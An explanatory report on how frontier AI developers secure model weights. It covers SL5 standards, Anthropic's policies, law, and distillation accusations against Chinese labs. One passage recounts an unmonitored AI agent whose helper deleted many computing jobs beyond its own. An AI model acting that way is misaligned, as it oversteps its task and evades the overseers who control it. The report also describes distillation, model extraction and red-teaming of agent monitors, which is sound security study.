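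Other links between sites pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, to guard against a flaw or hidden weakness in one of them. This gives less protection if both devices use the same mathematical method and that method fails. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* leaves open whether any long-distance link can be safe from a leading state, even with several such devices. It also leaves open whether suitable AI chips will be available in time, how tight the output cap should be, and whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

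The SL5 Task Force's standard largely avoids the conflict with serving customers by specifying that the protected network contain nothing the public can reach. The Task Force's *Threat Model* describes the main intended user as a company close to automating AI research, whose best models would earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers. If that is right, the strongest protection would go to the models that most need it. But the company would give up sales for as long as it kept such a model inside, and once it released the model, copies would have to go to data centres that connect to the outside.

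RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible for systems connected to the internet and built from products already on sale. It expected some of the necessary measures to need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Standard is consistent with this judgement because it sets a target two or three years away and excludes public connections. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the buildings and chips already exist when they decide. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks companies on the present path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

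A dedicated standard is useful partly because existing ones barely cover AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that existing standards don't classify weights as critical data, and that the fast links between AI chips have no points where a defender can inspect traffic or enforce rules. Government work is at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft that the US standards agency released in July, identifies gaps and gives basic recommendations.

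### Hardware that never releases the weights

The most ambitious way to serve customers without exposing the weights is to lock the weights inside the hardware that runs the model. Banks and the companies that certify websites already keep their most valuable cryptographic keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key to sign or decrypt data but never reveals it. RAND proposes a similar module for AI models. The weights would exist unencrypted only inside the module, which could run the model and do limited further training but would have no function for outputting the weights. Because this restriction would be part of the hardware, not even the developer's engineers could lift it.

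RAND considers this far more robust than anything else in its study, because it leaves few openings and depends less on people following rules. RAND expects all models in production at SL5 to run on such devices. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-proof weight module eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth.

In 2024 RAND knew of no existing device of this kind. A module that stores keys protects a few hundred bytes, while one for a frontier model would have to protect terabytes spread over many chips that exchange data at very high speed. Designers would have to decide how the modules pass weights to each other when demand rises, and how much freedom to give engineers who want to improve the model. RAND's specification is also incomplete, since it requires an enclosure that meets level 6 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for such devices that has only four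 levels.

The SL5 Task Force also wants AI chips to control access to their own memory without relying on the rest of the computer, encrypt all data that passes between them, and resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted. Current chips also can't stop someone from combining permitted operations in a way that leaks data. The task force mentions a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that addresses this by checking the order of operations as well as each operation. Because such features take years to develop, the task force urges AI companies to approach chip makers while designs can still be changed. Chips for 2028 are already well advanced, so a company that starts asking in 2027 may be too late to meet the standard's target.

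RAND's 2026 proposal for secure inference data centres divides the building's systems into strictly separate parts and connects them through data diodes, which physically let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would keep the critical components very simple and prove mathematically that they behave as intended. The design needs no new kind of chip. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, whose users can accept the restrictions. The centres are easier to secure than a commercial service, mainly because they do much less.

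RAND notes that even a perfect module would not stop people from misusing the legitimate interface. It would still have to return answers, and a customer could use them for distillation.

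## How well do AI companies protect their weights today?

The leading AI developers mostly say they can keep their weights from criminals, and some also mention rivals or dishonest employees. None has publicly claimed it can stop a state that targets it. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that standard, according to a security blogger's reading of the report (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

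### What each company promises

Companies set out their commitments in frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they will look for and the protections they will add if they find them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and companies often revise them, so the date of each version matters.

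| Developer | Framework | Attackers it aims to stop | What it leaves out or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Criminals, activists, corporate spies, untargeted state hacking, employees without access to the weights | States that target it, and insiders with access |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | RAND's SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research | It recommends these levels and doesn't claim to have reached them |
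| xAI | August 2025 | A "motivated non-state actor" | States |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Names controls, not classes of attacker | The standard for its most dangerous category of model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Full requirements for critical-risk models |
| Meta | February 2025 | Hacking and theft in general | Anything not technically feasible or commercially practical |

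Several of these promises depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that it might adopt its own measures only if other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. But the same version requires OpenAI to halt development of a model in its most dangerous category until it has worked out what security such a model needs.

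Taken literally, xAI's promise to stop motivated non-state actors goes further than Anthropic's promise. Such an actor could be a technology giant with a budget as large as a spy agency's, and Anthropic's promise excludes about ten organisations of that kind. But xAI has published much less about how it would stop them.

Chinese developers have said less about weight security. Many also have less to protect, since most of the known Chinese frontier models are completely open-weight, according to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*. Alibaba and ByteDance, however, have kept some of their strongest models closed. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, signed joint safety commitments that covered the security of their infrastructure but did not specify any class of attacker.

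### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has given one of the fuller public accounts of how a developer protects its weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. ASL-3 includes measures that make the model harder to misuse and a security standard meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

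Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers the standard covers: activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic, the ten or so non-state groups with state-level resources, insiders working for a state, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by access rather than skill, as anyone who has access to the systems that process weights or can request it for a limited time.

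This definition excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. An engineer with no hacking experience counts as a sophisticated insider if their job includes working with the model. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders who already have significant access, so a company could meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and still fall well short of SL3.

Anthropic left states out because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm with weapons, presumably since states that want such weapons have their own experts. That is a sensible way to judge which thefts would most increase the danger from weapons, but it doesn't address states that want the model for espionage, hacking or AI research, which are the uses that would make a frontier model most worth stealing.

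To meet the standard, Anthropic added more than 100 controls. Most follow practices at other security-conscious companies, such as requiring a second person to approve any access to the weights and allowing only approved software on staff computers. In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data more experimental and still preliminary. It hoped to tighten them until even a thief who had taken over much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out unnoticed.

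Anthropic had expected to need 5 to 10% of its employees for security, and reported that 5.2% were in "security and security-adjacent roles". It also requires outside companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including independent testing and protection against their own insiders.

### What has changed since

Anthropic narrowed the standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before first applying it. Its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An amended footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, according to the version history on the company's website (Anthropic, 2026).

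Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026, with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In 2023, it had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Under the new policy, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections by itself. For the industry, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could automate AI research and for models that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams of experts, make biological or chemical weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19 did. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations alone.

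Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps this division. Anthropic also aims to follow the recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Separately, it promises to delay development if it has developed or is about to develop a model able to automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

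Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that paused alone would fall behind and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. When it announced the new policy, it also cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

How well the first argument applies to theft depends on how close the competitors are. If three companies have equally capable models, a thief can steal the least protected one, so the expensive defences of the other two do little for the world. If one company is well ahead, only its weights give the thief the extra ability, so its security matters a great deal whatever the others do. Anthropic's exception for a clear lead fits this reasoning, but the exception is weakened by the fact that Anthropic itself judges whether the lead exists.

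The new policy replaced a firm commitment with published goals, and the deadlines for some of these have changed. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a project to test what the company's work would be like under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

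By October 19, Anthropic had built a prototype, listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce some of them. It spent most of its effort measuring how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and gave less attention to the physical security that would have to accompany them. It now plans to run some inference in isolated environments "in the near future". A second project produced a tool that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, which should help reveal tampering with a model. While building the tool, Anthropic began to sign all its internal token traffic and found one harmless fault.

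In its current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres to the list because it is building its own. It says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The August risk report gives reasons to expect protecting the weights to get harder: new data centres with uneven security add places to attack, the models' abilities improve faster than defences, and stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways to use or copy its models.

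### Who counts as an insider?

Anthropic's policy promised to protect its model weights against corporate espionage teams. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies' data centres hold copies of the weights. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that a determined executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights from its own machines, and concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its commitment. This was disputed in late 2025, and the answer depends largely on a word that the policy left undefined.

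Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in all its cloud environments. He then said that the May 2025 amendment on sophisticated insiders dealt with the objection. Another Anthropic employee said the policy did not cover theft ordered by a partner's executives. But the employee said Anthropic should stop attacks by partner staff who have physical access to the machines but are not authorised to see the weights.

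Habryka had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, of whom perhaps 50 to 100 had the relevant access, and estimated that the wider meaning would include 2,000 to 3,000 people. The Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights. The two were partly counting different groups, since many more people can reach a machine than have permission to read what is on it.

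Such a theft is unlikely in any one year. Habryka's personal guess was about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and all three companies would risk prosecution and losing the trust of every other cloud customer. The argument is stronger as a criticism of the policy's wording. If experienced readers can't tell whether the policy covers attacks by the staff of Anthropic's largest suppliers, they can't judge whether Anthropic is keeping its promise.

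### Outside estimates

The most specific outside estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead the SL5 Task Force. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) judged that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving firmly towards SL3. The most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, while some were much further behind. Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, which RAND's SL2 measures forbid.

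Thiergart based this personal estimate on dealings with the companies and didn't score individual developers. The task force's contacts make it better informed than most outside opinion, but Thiergart was arguing for more investment in security, and the estimate is now 18 months old. It is fairly consistent with Anthropic's statement of August 2026 that no frontier developer can reliably stop state attackers. That statement is better evidence about Anthropic than about its competitors, whose systems Anthropic can't inspect.

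The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes security across developers as uneven and possibly insufficient. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content. The report reviews existing research and did not involve inspecting data centres or testing defences, so its judgement can't be much more precise than what companies and researchers have published.

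Safety indexes provide only limited evidence of how well companies protect their weights. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D. The panel relied on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. It graded six areas, including risk assessment and "information sharing" (openness with the public), but did not grade weight security separately. AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, did score security separately, but it also relied on what companies had disclosed, so a company that described its defences well could outscore one that had better defences but disclosed less.

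### Why outsiders can't check

Some secrecy about defences is justified, because a full description would help attackers. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outbound data, approval by two people and separated networks. According to rud.is, Anthropic hid caveats on six of the ten in the public version, without identifying the six. Readers can therefore tell that most of the controls have some weakness or exception, but not how serious it is. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do.

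Independent auditors see more, but their findings normally stay private. Anthropic holds several security certifications that required audits, and in 2025 it said earlier outside audits of its ASL-3 design had produced important suggestions for improvement, which it did not publish. The certifications are good evidence that a company manages security in an orderly way, but they were not designed to show whether it could withstand a foreign intelligence service.

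A company may also not see everything that happens on its own systems. rud.is recounts an incident from the August report in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's AI use or the helpers that the agent started. One of the helpers deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. A thief with the same access would have been much harder to notice, because copying a file removes nothing.

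In another case, contractors at outside firms obtained a key that gave them unauthorized access to models, including Mythos Preview. The access lasted several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it in April 2026 from an outside tip rather than its own monitoring, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic then contained it quickly, within 90 minutes, and found that nobody had taken weights.

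An outside reviewer with full access could settle many of these questions without publishing anything useful to an attacker. The reviewer could confirm that the company knows where every copy of its weights is, count the people who can reach them, and report how often staff bypass the two-person rule. Skilled testers could also stage a mock theft. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Although that exercise did not test weight protection, it shows that a short review with real access can find weaknesses the company had missed.

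Such a review could more easily show that a company falls short of SL3 than that it has reached SL4, and it could not rule out that the weights had already been stolen.

Anthropic's current policy requires a review of this general kind when a risk report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic says the reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, will see almost everything, and will comment publicly on the company's reasoning and on whether the redactions are justified. The review covers the whole risk report, so weight security would be only one part. Anthropic also commissions a check about once a year on whether it has followed its own procedures, but the check doesn't cover the results of those procedures. In October it promised a proposal, due on December 15, 2026, on how governments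 could fund and protect independent evaluators who work inside AI companies.

### What the law requires

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish its plan, on December 19, 2025.

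The law sets no minimum level of security. A developer decides what to promise, may leave out details to protect trade secrets or its own security, and must then keep its promises. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. That is about 0.2% of what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent training Grok 4, so the fine is a small incentive next to the value of the weights. The law mainly makes voluntary statements enforceable in court, which could also encourage companies to promise less.

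The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders, and take measures suited to stopping them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

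A March 2025 draft named RAND's SL3 as a minimum. The final text lets each company define its own goal, which allows for different circumstances but makes companies harder to compare. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, a far stronger incentive than California's.

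In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and attached security conditions to some foreign data centres. On May 13, two days before companies were due to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it would withdraw it.

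The rule would have affected where companies legally placed their weights, and so how many copies were within reach of foreign governments. It would have done little to prevent theft from a server in California, because it relied on companies applying for export licences. NIST's draft recommendations cover security at US data centres, but they are voluntary.

American trade secret law also gives AI companies an indirect duty to protect their weights, because an owner can sue over a stolen secret only if it took reasonable measures to protect the secret. Courts don't expect a private company to have had the security of a military base, so the rule encourages little more than ordinary good practice.

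### Government help and its price

AI companies have asked for government help for years. In July 2023 Anthropic proposed treating advanced AI somewhat like critical infrastructure, such as power grids, with close cooperation between companies and the government. The US National Security Agency opened an AI Security Center that year to share advice and information about threats with industry. Companies can easily accept such advice, but if a warning omits classified details, they may not be able to work out which of their systems to fix.

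Thiergart suggests stronger forms of help. Intelligence agencies could test companies' systems by attacking them, as Nevo also proposes. Governments could fund security research, and could offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a high security level. These rewards would help offset the cost of security, which a company bears alone even though its country and competitors share the benefit. However, someone would have to certify that a company had reached the required level, and there is no accepted way to do that yet.

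The closer forms of cooperation would change how a company works. Thiergart considers the US process for security clearances too slow for the industry and points out that many technical staff, including some in very hard-to-fill positions, are not US citizens. A company that reserved sensitive work for cleared citizens could lose people it needs and push them towards foreign competitors. In Thiergart's view, separating information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would reduce productivity too much, and few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote site beside a data centre.

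A company that lets an agency test its defences also shows that agency where they are weak. An American developer worried mainly about China may readily accept this, but its foreign customers may object, particularly if they put confidential material into the model. Employees who oppose military or intelligence work may object too.

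## Can an attacker get the abilities without the weights?

An attacker can get many of a model's abilities without its weights. The cheapest way is distillation, in which a company collects a model's answers and trains its own model on them. A company can also take the ideas behind a model and build a comparable one. Both methods avoid the guards, output caps and encryption that protect the weights, though neither produces an exact copy.

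### What distillation copies

AI developers often distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) describes distillation as transferring knowledge from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Developers of language models have usually done this in post-training, where the student learns from instructions and the teacher's responses to them. Peng and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Chinese company now called Z.ai, extended it to pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

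Training adjusts the student's weights until the student tends to answer as the teacher did. It learns, for example, how to break a problem into steps, when to use a tool and how to check a program for mistakes. Written-out reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the steps to an answer as well as the answer itself.

A distiller needs only the same access to the model that every customer gets. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a request for a careful, fully reasoned analysis of some data, which any business might want. The request becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A developer can't refuse such requests one by one without turning away honest customers. Its terms of service can forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, but this works only if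 customers honour the terms.

The student ends up similar to the teacher but not identical, because it has its own design and earlier training and learns from only a sample of the teacher's answers. It may match the teacher on the kinds of tasks in the sample but do much worse on others. It may also be too small to benefit fully from the teacher's answers. Models with up to about three billion weights often learn more from short, simple reasoning than from a large teacher's long explanations.

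Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, which is plausible because the distiller chooses which answers to train on. But the distiller can learn only from answers that the developer's filters let through, while someone who steals the weights can also generate the answers those filters would block.

Model extraction is a different technique, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights themselves from the model's answers. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a way to recover the last layer of some commercial language models through the API, and the affected companies changed their interfaces to make this harder. In a model with 70 billion weights, that layer might hold about one billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. No published result comes close to recovering a whole frontier model.

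### What American developers and agencies report

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had been distilling its models. OpenAI told a House committee that employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had got round its access restrictions to collect answers, according to Just Security. Google described a case of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reports. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it accused seven laboratories based in China of distilling its models, including Alibaba's, which it said had run the largest campaign, according to ThePrint.

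The table gives Anthropic's counts. The last two columns are rough estimates that assume 2,000 tokens per exchange and 4.5 bytes per token.

| Company accused | Date of Anthropic's account | Exchanges | Estimated text | Estimated storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 0.3 billion tokens | 1.4 GB |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 6.8 billion tokens | 31 GB |
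| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | 26 billion tokens | 117 GB |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million | 302 billion tokens | 1,360 GB |

On these assumptions, all four collections together would fit on one portable drive. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) involved the company's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos class, and that was a case of distillation.

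The US government has made the same accusation in increasingly strong terms. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation, mostly by groups based in China. On September 8 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They accuse Z.ai alone of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus (Stan, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). They think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the activity, which is a weaker charge than ordering it.

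The agencies recommend that American developers look for unusual requests, accounts and patterns of use, and share what they find with each other and with the cloud companies and resellers that carry their models. Sharing should help, since each company sees only part of a campaign. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers so the answers are less useful for training.

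Altering answers could harm honest customers. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a distiller, and a developer's test flags 90% of distillers and 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 customers, it would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers, so more than 90% of the customers who received altered answers would be honest. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that don't make the service worse for legitimate customers, but it has not published results.

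On November 20 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the findings of a seven-month investigation: much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American companies are helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models. The committees received classified briefings and consulted frontier developers, so they may have seen evidence that the public hasn't. But they also drew on the September advisory, so their findings don't independently confirm it.

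### How China and the accused companies replied

China's government denies the accusations and also defends the practice. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the advisory's claims unfounded and credited China's own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The state-run *Global Times* reported that the Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

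In an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, the Commerce Ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, shows the ministry rejecting the accusation and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both could be true, but widespread distillation is not evidence that the accusation is false. The ministry's complaint of a double standard resembles one that authors and websites make against the American laboratories, which often trained on their work without permission.

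The companies have said less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to do its research, distil Fable, and train and release K3 in 15 days (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

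Xia's point is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 on Fable's answers from the start. It is weaker against Moonshot having used them late in post-training, which can take much less time than the main training run. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, about five weeks before K3's release.

### Is distillation the core of these companies' progress?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, a stronger claim than others have made. Anthropic, which can see the traffic on its own service, says that the recent advances of Chinese laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities from American models. The House chairmen attribute "much of" China's apparent progress to distillation.

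The agencies base their judgement on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. However, the amount of text a company collects is a poor guide to how much it gains, because a small amount of well-chosen text can have a large effect. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 0.3 billion tokens from Claude would be about 0.002% of that. Yet *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* found that fewer than 920 examples notably improved a base model's reasoning. The distilled model did better than models that had learned to reason purely by trial and error, and it looked at problems from several perspectives more often.

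That experiment comes closest to measuring how much distillation adds, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The base model had probably already learned most of what it needed, and the examples taught it to use that knowledge. A company close to the frontier already has models that reason well, so it might gain much less from each additional example.

Some details in the advisory also weaken its case. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. At least eight of the 12 came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have been thinking of later updates to R1 and V3, but GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August 2025 or later. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The companies may still have distilled American models,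 and Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. But these details are a reason not to accept the agencies' broader conclusion on trust.

The agencies also say that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. According to RAND, the figure has a much larger omission, because it covers only the final training run. Outside analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, buying even the 302 billion tokens of answers estimated for Alibaba would cost only about $4.5 million. Distillation saves a company what it would otherwise have spent on producing equally good training data, but the agencies' summary gives no figure for that.

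Several researchers give more credit to the companies' own engineering. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and that some highlighted K3's technical innovations. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models give a new model an efficient start in reasoning, but argues that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing them wouldn't slow it much. RAND credits better methods, at least in part, for DeepSeek's strong results with relatively little computing. It counts distillation from reasoning models among those methods, but distillation doesn't always mean copying a rival, since DeepSeek has also distilled its own models.

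Spending on computing also suggests that Z.ai runs many experiments of its own. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs take up only about 12% of its computing for research and development, close to the 10% or so at OpenAI. If distillation had largely replaced research at Z.ai, final runs would probably take up most of that computing. This is only modest evidence, because the rest could include the production of artificial training data.

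There is also good evidence that the companies value distillation highly. Anthropic says when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 as showing a deliberate effort to distil the reasoning of frontier models. Researchers linked to the Chinese military and defence industry wrote many of the papers on avoiding detection, so the interest goes beyond companies. But this is evidence of intent, and a company may eagerly collect data that only modestly improves its final model.

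Some companies probably depend on distillation more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories need it most because they lack the data that large technology companies get from their other businesses. That argument predates Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, which has plenty of its own data. If the accusation is correct, Alibaba found it worthwhile to distill on a very large scale, even though it might have managed without doing so.

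A direct test would be to train two versions of the same model, one with the American answers and one without, and compare them. The accused companies could do this but have little reason to publish the result. Successfully blocking their access would be a rougher test. If their progress then slowed sharply, the agencies' claim would look much stronger, unless something else had changed at the same time, such as a shortage of chips. Distillation probably saves these companies time, especially on reasoning and programming, but the public evidence so far doesn't establish that it is the core of their work.

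### Taking ideas instead of files

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers methods for designing and training a model, improving it afterwards and running it more efficiently. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. Someone who stole this method before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

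A valuable idea can be short enough to explain in a few sentences, so a cap on outgoing data wouldn't stop it from leaking. One example is the attention mechanism, which lets a model weigh the relevance of different parts of a text and is central to almost all modern language models. RAND says an idea of this kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. RAND also found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect, so a company can't count on its most important secrets being the hardest to steal.

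A company can't keep ideas only on guarded servers, as it can with weights, because ideas are spread across code, documents and people. RAND lists 44 ways ideas can leak, most of them taken from its study of weights. It added six, mainly because people can pass on an idea without copying a file.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means limiting each person's knowledge to what their work requires. At the second of its five levels for protecting ideas, teams avoid sharing sensitive research more widely than necessary. The third level adds formal lists of who may know what, and the fourth uses encryption to keep the groups' data apart. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups, and staff face travel restrictions and may have to live on site. These rules can slow the research they protect, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from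 different areas. RAND says a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its ideas.

A stolen training method is of little use to an attacker without the computing power, data and skilled engineers to apply it. A criminal gang could do little except sell it, while a rival laboratory could use it in its next model. Ideas also lose their value as others discover them independently. Some become partly visible as soon as the developer sells a product based on them. When models that reason at length before answering came out, for example, competitors saw that the approach worked and had good reason to try it themselves.

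### What a stronger lock still protects

These other routes reduce the benefit of protecting the weights of a model sold to the public. Output caps do little to stop distillation because it needs so little data. RAND's SL4 cap allows a 1 TB model to output 50 GB a year, which is about 11 billion tokens of English text, more than the table's estimates for DeepSeek and Moonshot combined. The check by Rinberg and colleagues wouldn't stop distillation either, because a distiller wants genuine answers.

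Securing a model's weights protects the difference between the original model and the best imitation a rival can make. Suppose a rival is 12 months behind and could cut this to four months through distillation. Stealing the weights would then gain it four months instead of 12, so preventing the theft would preserve only a third as much of the developer's lead. These figures are illustrative, but any improvement in distillation makes securing the weights less valuable in the same way.

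The weights are still worth protecting. A stolen copy has even the abilities that a distiller never thought to sample, and its holder doesn't have to train a model. This makes a stolen copy particularly useful to an intelligence service without access to a strong AI laboratory.

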